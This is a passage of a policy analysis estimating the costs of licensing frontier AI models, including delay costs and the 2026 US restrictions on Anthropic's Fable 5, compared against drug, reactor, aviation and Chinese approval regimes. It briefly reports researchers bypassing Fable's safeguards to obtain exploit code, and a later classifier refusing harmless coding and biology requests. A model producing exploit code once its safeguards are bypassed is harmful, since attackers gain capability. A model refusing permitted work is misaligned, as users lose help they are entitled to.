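In the middle estimates, licensing cost as a share of training cost is almost 100 times as high for the small developer as for the leading company. Critics of licensing argue that it would protect the companies already at the top. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that only a handful of companies would be able to develop state-of-the-art models, which would increase industry concentration that they already consider harmful.

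Some evidence suggests that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. The Commission's study estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year. A company with 100 employees would pay €264,400 to €401,450. The smaller firm would therefore pay about 80% as much with half the staff. This result follows partly from the study's assumption that half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed, so it is only limited evidence of a heavier burden on small firms.

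Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid making regulated AI. That would lower the total cost of compliance but also reduce competition. Counting compliance costs alone also misses disproportionate effects on small firms and costs that companies pass on to customers, according to economic modelling for the UK Government.

Much of the critics' case doesn't depend on how much licensing costs, though. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) objects that a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the leaders'. He argues that the licensing board would become extremely powerful, and that the companies it oversees would have strong reasons to try to influence it. He also worries that insiders at a few companies would have full use of their models while everyone else got a restricted service.

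Howard thought that GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million to train, and that thousands of large companies could afford that much. A $5.5 million licence would add 5.5% to the training cost, which would probably not stop them. Being refused a licence would stop them, and a board that favoured companies it already knew might do so too.

The US Federal Communications Commission oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Tom Wheeler, who chaired it from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that these licences gave their holders economic power, which they turned into political power and used to weaken their obligations.

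The comparison with radio licensing is imperfect. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interference, so each licence shuts others out, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard. But licensed AI companies could still lobby for a standard that suited them, as the broadcasters did.

Wheeler would instead set standards of behaviour for everyone who offers AI and have a new federal agency enforce them. This would avoid giving a few companies a "golden ticket", but it could bring many more small firms under regulation. Whether those firms would be better off depends on how much work the standards required.

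### Thresholds

The simplest way to keep a fixed licensing cost from weighing most heavily on small developers is to require licenses only above a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists compute's link to spending as an advantage, because it lets a regulator concentrate on the companies with the most resources. With a fixed cost of $5.5 million, a threshold equivalent to $100 million of training would keep the licensing share at or below 5.5%. A $1 billion threshold would keep it at or below about 0.6%. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly covers only frontier systems, which it describes as costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

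A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also have exempted Falcon, a leading open model of 2023 that the critics used as an example. Falcon was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, and even at full speed those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated from the same figures that training it could cost less than $1 million. Without a threshold, a $2 million licence would have more than doubled that cost.

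If the threshold is low, even light duties can add a large share to the cost of training. The EU treats most models above 10^23 FLOP that generate text, images or video as general-purpose models, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Computing for a 10^23 FLOP run costs about $70,000, so a form that took 100 hours at $150 an hour would add $15,000, or about 21%.

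Thresholds don't settle whether open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, could be licensed. Above the threshold, a developer may be able to afford the application for such a model but still not win approval. Howard points out that an open model can't come with the same safety guarantees as a closed one, even if both were trained identically, because users can retrain it for any purpose. If a regulator insisted on those guarantees, the developer could not release the weights, even if the fee were lower.

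Whether a firm that adapts an open model needs a licence depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the original. In the earlier example, a start-up spends $2 million improving a free model. If the original took 10^26 FLOP to train and the law counts that compute, the start-up needs a licence. At the small developer's middle cost of $4 million, the licence would cost twice what the start-up spent on training. If the law counts only the new work, the start-up is exempt, even if its changes removed the safeguards that made the original acceptable.

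### Exemptions

Legislators could instead exempt companies below a certain revenue or number of employees. This would protect small companies whatever they train, but a company that grew past the limit might go from paying nothing to paying $4 million per model. Some companies near the limit would presumably delay growing, or sell themselves to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Such sales would add to the concentration that the exemption was meant to prevent.

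Tiers like those Salvador suggests would make the change less sudden. For the developer with a $5 million run, the light filing estimated earlier would cost $50,000 to $150,000, or 1% to 3% of the training cost.

An exemption for small firms would also cover most firms that adapt open models, whether their changes were harmless or dangerous. A small firm can release a modified model to millions of people, so its size is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Exempting every open-weight model would be riskier. Wheeler already thinks that freely available models leave a "huge hole" in any licensing system, and this exemption would write that hole into the rules. A large developer could publish its weights to avoid applying for a license.

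### Fees scaled to size

If developers pay for the regulator, the law can require larger developers to pay more. Suppose the regulator needs $50 million a year and reviews 20 models, of which ten cost $660 million each to train and ten cost $5 million each. Equal fees would be $2.5 million per model. If fees were proportional to training costs, every developer would pay about 0.75% of its training cost.

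| | Equal fees | Proportional fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a $660 million model | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Total licensing cost as a share | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Fee for a $5 million model | $2.5 million | $38,000 |
| Total licensing cost as a share | 80% | 31% |

In the formula, this moves the regulator's budget from F to v, which helps the small developer a great deal and costs the large one very little. But the small developer's remaining 31% is almost entirely its own staff time, outside fees and testing, which cheaper applications don't reduce.

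Subsidies could reduce those costs. Participants in the Commission study's workshop suggested that small companies share testing and quality systems, and said that Singapore subsidises such companies' testing. The European Medicines Agency gets about 86% of its budget from fees and charges, while its EU funding mainly supports particular policies, including help for small companies. A similar mix of fees and public funding could pay for a small AI developer's tests as well as its application.

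Fees scaled to revenue work badly for open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it and so pay a low fee, leaving other developers to cover the cost of its review. Fees based on training costs would avoid this, but a non-profit laboratory whose one large training run was donated would then have to find the money for the fee.

Firms that adapt open models would pay very little under either method, but they may lack information they need for the application. They may have to report what data went into the original model and how its abilities developed during training, which they often can't find out. The regulator could let them rely on the original developer's safety case and document only their own changes. That would reduce the work considerably, but only if the original developer had filed a safety case and the changes left its main arguments intact.

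## Pricing the wait for a decision

In the middle estimate, licensing a frontier model costs a leading developer about $5.5 million, including its part of the regulator's budget. That cost stops growing once the staff on both sides have finished their work. The cost of waiting grows every day until the regulator decides, even if the application is lying unread in a queue. A simple formula gives its size:

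Delay cost = (days added to the release date × profit lost per day) + idle staff and computing − the part of these that the company can use for other work

As in the Australian guidance, only the days the law adds should count. If a review takes 60 days from the end of training, and the company would have spent the first 21 days testing the model anyway, the law adds 39 days. If the company finds a serious fault during those 39 days and would have delayed the release to repair it, the repair time doesn't count either.

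Most customers keep paying for the old model while they wait for the new one, so each day of delay costs the company only the extra sales the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of serving them.

### What a day costs a leading developer

Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September, or about $185 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). No public source shows how much of this a single new model adds. If the share is 10%, each day of delay costs about $18.5 million in sales.

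The example assumes a profit margin of 50% on the lost sales, so the company loses $9.25 million of profit a day. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, but that figure deducts research spending, which continues while a model waits for approval. The margin used here should deduct only costs that rise with sales, such as the computing used to serve customers. If serving customers took a third of the quarter's compute bill of nearly $10 billion, it came to about 20% of revenue, which would leave a margin of up to 80%. The lower figure of 50% allows for other costs that rise with sales.

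Idle resources add a little more. If the company has set aside chips and staff for the launch at a cost of $3 million a day, and can use three-quarters of them for something else, the idle quarter costs $0.75 million a day. The real figure may be lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter and paid high prices for short-term supply. Adding the $0.75 million brings the total to $10 million a day.

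This assumes that the company never recovers the sales. It might recover most of them if customers bought the model later. Suppose that the model would earn $1.67 billion in profit over the 180 days before its successor replaced it, and that the regulator's delay pushes back the successor too. The company still gets the $1.67 billion, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, each day of waiting costs it about $0.45 million, or $1.2 million including the idle resources.

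| Wait added by the law | Sales postponed | Sales lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $17 million | $140 million |
| Two months (60 days) | $72 million | $600 million |
| One year | $440 million | $3.65 billion |

If rivals take the sales, the cost of delay exceeds the $5.5 million cost of paperwork and review after about 13 hours. If customers wait, this happens between the fourth and fifth day. The result doesn't depend much on the share of revenue the model is assumed to add. Even if the model added only 1%, the cost of delay would reach $5.5 million in just over three days if every sale were lost.

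If a developer loses sales while it waits for a decision, a two-week wait would cost about a fifth as much as a $660 million training run, and a two-month wait about nine-tenths as much. The paperwork for the same model comes to 0.8% of the training cost. Belfield's claim that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs could therefore be true of staff time but not of the licence as a whole.

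The one-year figures are the least reliable. If the successor is not delayed, the old model would have stopped selling after six months, so the most the company could lose on it is about $1.7 billion plus idle costs. The $3.65 billion applies only if the regulator also delays every later model by a year. The formula may also understate the loss, because it leaves out later spending by customers who move to a rival and never return.

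For a small developer, the paperwork can easily cost more than the wait. Suppose a company has 20 people, no revenue yet and staff costs of $5.4 million a year. A 60-day wait in which none of them could do anything useful would cost it about $0.9 million, compared with $4 million for the licence in the middle estimate. The wait would cost more than the licence only if it lasted over nine months. The company might run out of cash before then, in which case it would lose everything it had spent on the model.

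### What society loses

A developer can lose much more from a delay than society does. If a business gives up waiting for Anthropic's model and buys OpenAI's, Anthropic loses a sale and OpenAI gains one. The business loses only the difference between the two products, which may be small. Adding up every developer's lost sales would therefore greatly overstate the cost to the economy.

When every developer has to wait, none gains on its rivals, but all customers go without the better models. The customers' loss can be larger than the developers', because people usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Some customers may also need the models for safety. Companies that run critical infrastructure use Anthropic's most capable models to find weaknesses in their own software, and a delay gives attackers longer to find those weaknesses first.

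A government may also count a sale lost to a foreign competitor as a national loss. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries if Washington could cut off American ones, though it saw no real European alternative. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that American developers could lose ground to Chinese ones simply because nobody has told them what they may release.

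### The restrictions of June and July 2026

Both warnings came after the US government took a leading model away from the public for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any power to require licences, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of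 the security concern.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI faced a delay two weeks later. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, but released it only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. According to the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government permitted a broad launch on 8 July.

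| Model | Start of restriction | End of restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Controls lifted 30 June, public access restored 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June for selected US organisations, later for others | 14 days or more |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June (limited release) | 8 July | 12 days |

More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

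Neither company seems to have published how much it lost. If we keep the earlier assumptions but use Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, 19 days would have cost about $120 million in profit. That may be too high, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

Anthropic's quarterly accounts don't show how much the suspension cost the company. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew by 144%. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competitors, complaints about the quality of some Claude models and the rules on keeping Fable customers' data. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mostly on expensive short-term computing.

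Investors may have cared more about the precedent than about the lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. But the estimated chance that the company would go public by that month fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its forecast valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The low end recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's judgements, and Anthropic went public in November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast made during the suspension.

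Some costs continued after access returned. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained within days about restricted coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. The classifier is a substantive compliance cost under the definitions used for the licence, and much of the rest resembles the work of hosting evaluators.

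### The security case and Dean Ball's criticism

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for attacks. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, the White House also worried about China's access. Anthropic's own description supports some of this concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who removed them completely would have had Mythos. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the model's abilities justified a cautious release, and points out that users can break the safeguards on any public model.

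Anthropic replies that the Amazon technique did not come close to removing the safeguards. It says that when it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company argues that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything.

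Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, and David Sacks said at the time that the company had refused to fix the problem. Still, an unpublished report and a hurried deadline left officials in a difficult position. They could lift a suspension later but could not undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. That seems to justify a few days' suspension while experts established how much the technique exposed. It is harder to judge whether it justified 19 days, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard that Fable had failed to meet.

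The policy researcher Dean Ball objects mainly to the lack of a standard. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he imagines a United States with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, where officials boast that they will never license medicines. One company then warns that its new cancer drug is lethal at a slightly higher dose. The government offers developers a voluntary safety review, and within weeks it goes from almost no control to strict control that experts can't make sense of. Ball thinks the same happened with AI. Under official policy, Anthropic could release Fable without permission, but after months of disputes with the administration, the company would have been wise to get permission anyway.

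Informal licensing of this kind has a cost even when the government approves a model promptly. If a developer sees a 20% chance of a 60-day restriction, its expected delay is 12 days, or $120 million at the example's rate. It would probably prefer a fixed 12-day wait, because it could then tell customers when the model would arrive and rent chips for that date. Anthropic had already tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total, and could not have known this was insufficient.

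In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which might have removed some of the uncertainty. A few days earlier, Hess (2026) had listed the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*: how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether developers could really decline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the text was final but would not describe it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials met companies to discuss it the next day. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details were still confidential that week.

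Developers at the meeting presumably know more than the public, but a newcomer can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen. Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

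### Designs that shorten the wait

A statute would give developers a process they could plan for, but they would still have to wait for a decision. Legislators can shorten the wait in several ways, each of which gives up some safety.

**Review during training** saves the most time with the least loss of scrutiny. If officials examine the developer's security, plans and early test results while the model is still training, only the final tests remain when training ends. If 40 days of a 60-day review take place during training and the other 20 overlap with the company's own testing, the law adds no days. Anthropic's promise of early access and staff support would allow something similar, and Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as accepting evaluators who work inside the company.

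However, early tests are run on an unfinished model. Post-training can add abilities late, as can tools the developer connects just before launch. Officials who have approved most of an application may be reluctant to start again, and they may grow sympathetic to people they have worked beside for months. The regulator would need to repeat its most important tests on the final version, and it should be less willing to shorten these than any others.

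Fixed deadlines limit a company's loss and let it plan. At $10 million a day, a 14-day limit caps the loss at $140 million and a 30-day limit at $300 million. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a limit in June. The safety risk is that an understaffed office will review a model superficially to meet its deadline. A limited extension would reduce that risk but bring back some uncertainty.

A deadline has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Under **approval by default**, the company may go ahead. This protects developers from neglect and gives the politicians who oversee the regulator a strong reason to fund it properly. But a dangerous model could then reach the public whenever the regulator was too busy to review it in time, which was Khan's objection to OpenAI's proposal. A developer could exploit this by filing when the regulator is busy,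 or by sending a long application with the difficult parts at the end.

Automatically approving a routine renewal seems reasonable if the regulator fails to answer within 30 days. A new model that is more capable than any before it should need an explicit decision, because a mistake there would do the most harm. Most of the seven yearly applications in the middle case are renewals, changes or second filings, so automatic approval could remove many waits without affecting the reviews that matter most.

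**Licensing companies instead of models** would remove the wait for each release. A developer would wait once, at the start, and could then release models as fast as its own procedures allowed. Ball argued for this approach, using banking as the example, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026).

The weakness of a company licence is that a well-run company can still build a model with abilities it didn't expect, and the regulator might learn of the danger only after release. Officials might then hesitate to withdraw the licence, because that would stop all of the company's models at once. Fable and Mythos are also a good reason to review each release separately. They came from the same company and training run, but Anthropic considered only one of them safe for the public. A company licence would work better if the regulator could also suspend a single model for a limited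 time.

**Temporary permission** lets a company sell to a limited group while the review continues. Mythos 5 returned on roughly these terms, and GPT-5.6 launched the same way. If the limited group brings in 30% of the new model's expected sales, the loss from waiting falls from $10 million a day to about $7.2 million. The first users may also find faults that testers missed.

Even trusted users can leak access or have it stolen, though, and each additional customer increases the risk. Permission can be hard to withdraw once hospitals or banks have built the model into their systems. Someone must also choose the first users, who gain an advantage over everyone else. Published criteria for choosing them would make favouritism harder, but OpenAI simply shared its list of partners with the government.

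### When delay is the purpose

All of these designs treat waiting as waste, but some supporters of licensing want a delay between when a company builds a powerful model and when everyone can use it. Anthropic did this voluntarily in 2026. It gave selected organisations an early version of Mythos in April so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, and released Fable to the public two months later, which gave defenders a head start over attackers.

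A broader version of the argument is that society as a whole needs time to adapt. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its international peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement (Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). Mowshowitz notes that the company's prospectus rules out slowing down alone. The worked example suggests a reason, which is that a developer that waits alone may lose $10 million a day to rivals, while one that waits along with all its rivals loses closer to $1.2 million.

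Whether a wait is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. A 60-day wait that costs society $600 million pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. This is the right comparison, even though nobody can measure a change that small with any confidence. An expensive delay can be worthwhile if the danger is real, but any delay prevents very little harm unless it leads someone to run a test, repair a flaw or prepare a defence.

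A slow regulator is a poor substitute for a deliberate pause, because the length of a queue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A queue also affects developers unequally, since the one at the back loses sales to the one at the front. Legislators who want a pause could set its length in law, apply it to every model above a given level of capability, and state what developers and defenders must do during it. An estimate of licensing costs should then list the pause separately from the time officials need for their review, because hiring more reviewers would shorten only the review.

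## Checking the estimate against existing licensing regimes

Many inputs to the AI estimate, including the 2,000 hours allowed for a review, are assumptions. Regulators of drugs, reactors and aircraft have long records of actual reviews, and China has required approval of public AI services since 2023. Five figures make these regimes comparable: the fee, the regulator's hours, the applicant's preparation, the length of the review, and the cost of developing the product. Licensing costs can then be calculated as a share of development cost, first for the application alone and then with the tests the regulator requires.

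### Drugs: a small fee and expensive trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must usually test it on people in three successive phases, then submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product.

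The cost of developing a drug is much less certain. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses per-patient prices from thousands of trial contracts to estimate direct spending on one successful drug at $172.7 million. Adding the cost of drugs that fail raises the estimate to $515.8 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million.

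Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started instead from what 268 companies told investors they spent on research. The median direct cost per drug was $150 million, or $708 million including failed drugs and the cost of capital. With those included, the mean was higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean by about a quarter. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found published estimates as high as $2.8 billion when failures are included.

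| Development cost of one drug | Amount | Current fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending, median (Mulcahy and colleagues) | $150 million | 3.1% |
| Direct spending, mean (Sertkaya and colleagues) | $172.7 million | 2.7% |
| With failures (Sertkaya and colleagues) | $515.8 million | 0.9% |
| With failures and capital, median (Mulcahy and colleagues) | $708 million | 0.6% |
| With failures and capital, mean (Sertkaya and colleagues) | $879.3 million | 0.5% |
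| Highest published estimate (Simoens and Huys) | $2,826 million | 0.2% |

The development costs are in 2018 or 2019 dollars, so the true shares are a little lower. The fee is small on any of these measures, but Sertkaya and colleagues put the three phases of trials at $117.4 million, or 68% of direct spending, compared with $2.6 million (1.5%) for the application and review. If all the trials count as a cost of licensing, licensing's share of direct spending rises from 1.5% to almost 70%, and studies after approval account for most of the rest.

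That figure is too high, because a drug company would run some trials even if the law didn't require them. It needs to know whether its product works, and doctors and insurers would want evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the regulator probably demands more evidence than the company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests. Nobody knows how many more. If half of trial spending went to this extra testing, licensing would account for about 36% of direct spending.

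Trials also take most of the time. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, a successful drug takes about 117 months to go from the start of laboratory and animal testing to approval. The three trial phases take 70 of those months and the FDA's review takes 16. Tying up money for that long adds $363.5 million to the expected cost of a drug, well over a hundred times the cost of the application and review.

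### How many hours a drug review takes

The FDA spent $290.4 million on 76 applications for new drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Of these, 34 had a standard review, which normally takes ten months, and 42 had a priority review, which takes six. The agency has never tracked the costs of the two separately, so it assumes that cost is inversely proportional to review time. A priority review therefore costs 1.67 times as much (10/6), which gives estimates of $2.79 million for a standard review and $4.66 million for a priority one.

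These sums can be converted into hours. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* shows that about two-thirds of the fees the agency spent in 2024 went to pay, and that an employee on the drug programme cost $227,401. If the same proportion applies to reviews, a standard review takes about eight person-years and a priority review about 14. At 1,600 productive hours a year, that is roughly 13,000 and 22,000 hours, or 6.5 to 11 times the 2,000 hours the estimate allows for a frontier model.

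A shorter deadline may therefore cost the regulator more. The multiplier of 1.67 is only an assumption, but the FDA cites research that supports a range of 1.48 to 2.35.

Reviewing new products is also a small part of what the drug programme does. In fiscal year 2024 it spent $1.38 billion from fees, and the law required at least another $279 million from other funds. The 76 reviews account for about 18% of the total. The rest of the spending includes advising companies during trials, reviewing changes to drugs already on sale, inspecting factories and watching for side effects. In the illustrative AI regulator, 25 of the 65 staff, or 38%, were reviewers. An AI regulator's other work would probably grow too, though less than the FDA's has, because companies replace AI models within months while drugs stay on sale for decades.

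Application fees supply a fifth of the FDA's target fee revenue, and yearly charges on approved products supply the rest. The agency pools all the money instead of matching each fee to a review. The $4.6 million application fee is therefore not based on the cost of reviewing that particular application, although it happens to be close to the cost of a priority review.

FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2024) estimates that the applicant's paperwork takes 1,921 hours per application. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $288,000, a small fraction of the fee. The time required is close to the 1,800 hours at the bottom of the range for a full AI safety case.

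The estimate of 1,921 hours is somewhat doubtful. An earlier FDA filing used exactly the same number, even though the FDA expected 503 applications then and 121 in 2024. The estimate amounts to about a year of one person's work, which seems little for a finished application that Carpenter and Ezell call "massive". But when the FDA invited comments on its estimates, it received none, whereas AI trade associations objected to 333 hours a year for a reporting duty. Perhaps drug companies see no point in disputing a few thousand hours when the trials cost over $100 million.

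### Reactors: paying the regulator by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills applicants for its staff's time. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* gives the 2026 rate as $337 an hour, or $154 for certain work on advanced reactors.

NuScale Power's small reactor is the best-documented recent case. NuScale applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017. NRC staff finished the technical review in August 2020, and the rule certifying the design followed in January 2023. NuScale said in 2020 that preparing the application had taken more than 2 million hours of labour and cost over $500 million. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company made about 2 million more pages available for the NRC to inspect.

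Those hours include much of the engineering. To show that a reactor will cool itself in an accident, a company must design the cooling system, build test rigs and run simulations, and it would have to do most of this for any careful customer. As with drug trials, there is no separate record of the work done only for the regulator.

The GAO estimated in 2015 that designing and licensing a new type of reactor would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees. The fees are between 2.5% and 7.5% of the total. At the roughly $270 an hour that the NRC charged at the time, they would pay for 185,000 to 280,000 hours of review. Adding NuScale's $500 million to the fees would raise their share of the total to between 28% and 58%.

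NuScale's experience also shows that a product can change before a long review ends. By the time the NRC certified the 50-megawatt design, the company had moved on to a 77-megawatt version, which needed a separate approval. A frontier AI developer that replaces its models every six months would have the same problem with any review that took years.

### Aircraft: letting the manufacturer check itself

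The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't generally charge American manufacturers for certifying a new airliner, so taxpayers bear the cost. The agency said it had spent about 200,000 hours on the Boeing 787, from application in 2003 to approval in 2011. The *Seattle Times* put the cost of the whole 787 programme at more than $32 billion. Even at $200 an hour, the FAA's work would come to $40 million, or about 0.1% of the programme's cost.

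The FAA spent five years and 110,000 hours certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an older aircraft. Those hours included work on 297 test flights.

These official hours leave out most of the checking. Under delegation, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking all this work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. His estimate covers the whole industry, so it can't be added to the hours for one aircraft, but it suggests that manufacturers' staff do far more of the checking than the FAA's.

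Elwell was testifying because two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. Congressional and government investigators later found that key FAA staff had not understood the change and that the FAA had delegated much of the relevant approval to Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

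The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its losses from the crisis at more than $18 billion, about ten times Elwell's annual figure for ending delegation everywhere. Government engineers might have missed the fault too, and the system had certified many safe aircraft, so these losses don't prove that delegation was a mistake. But the saving was visible every year before the crashes revealed the risk.

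Several AI proposals also rely on private parties for oversight, including the Center for AI Policy's 2025 model law, which uses private auditors. The 737 MAX case suggests that a small regulator should spend its limited hours on changes developers make after officials have reviewed the early plans, such as post-training.

### China's approval of public AI services

China has the nearest existing equivalent of an AI licence. Since August 2023, a company has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is officially called a filing, but in practice officials test the service and the company waits for their agreement before launching it, so it is a licence to release by the definitions used for the United States.

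By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national process, 238 of them during that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. By comparison, the high case for frontier AI assumed 60 new models a year. China can process more partly because its review is narrower.

A technical standard from early 2024 set out the tests. It listed 31 risks, including content that challenges the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not. People then had to check samples:

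| What the company checked by hand | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

No official estimate of the cost seems to exist, but the minimum work can be estimated from the standard. If each question takes five minutes to write and each sample three minutes to check, the total is about 530 hours, or 13 weeks for one person. That falls within the AI estimate of 330 to 1,000 hours for a light filing. A company that failed and had to retrain its model would have a higher total.

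The rules for generative AI set no clear deadline for the whole process. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials had visited one company's offices to test its model. The company failed without a clear explanation, asked its competitors what officials wanted, and passed on its second attempt some months later. Baidu gave a limited group access to its chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, when officials granted the first approvals. Baidu presumably spent some of that time improving the product.

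China requires approval for AI services based on their audience, whereas licensing by danger would depend on measures such as training compute or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A small chatbot for the public needs approval, but a much more powerful model that a company uses only internally does not. China's record therefore shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year against a fixed list, but it is little help in estimating how long officials would need to decide whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

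### Where drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell explain why that second decision is harder. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies test as the regulator instructs because they need its approval, and the regulator can make a sensible decision because it has the results.

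Licensing works for drugs because of conditions that people tend to take for granted. A drug is one molecule that stays the same, so the regulator knows what it is regulating. It also knows which companies make drugs, and they can hardly run a large trial in secret. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers help keep unapproved products off the market. Above all, scientists know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for instance, has standard measurements, and a trial of hundreds of patients can show how often it happens.

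Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are few leading developers, and their training runs are large enough that their computing suppliers could notice them. Some developers already have staff who document catastrophic risks. Like drug companies, developers are always working on new products, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation can shorten a drug company's wait for approval and improve its chances of getting it.

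The unit to be licensed is harder to define for AI than for drugs, because a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and the result may be more dangerous than what the regulator tested. Approval only at release may also come too late, because an unreleased model is worth stealing, whereas a drug maker's failed products do little harm.

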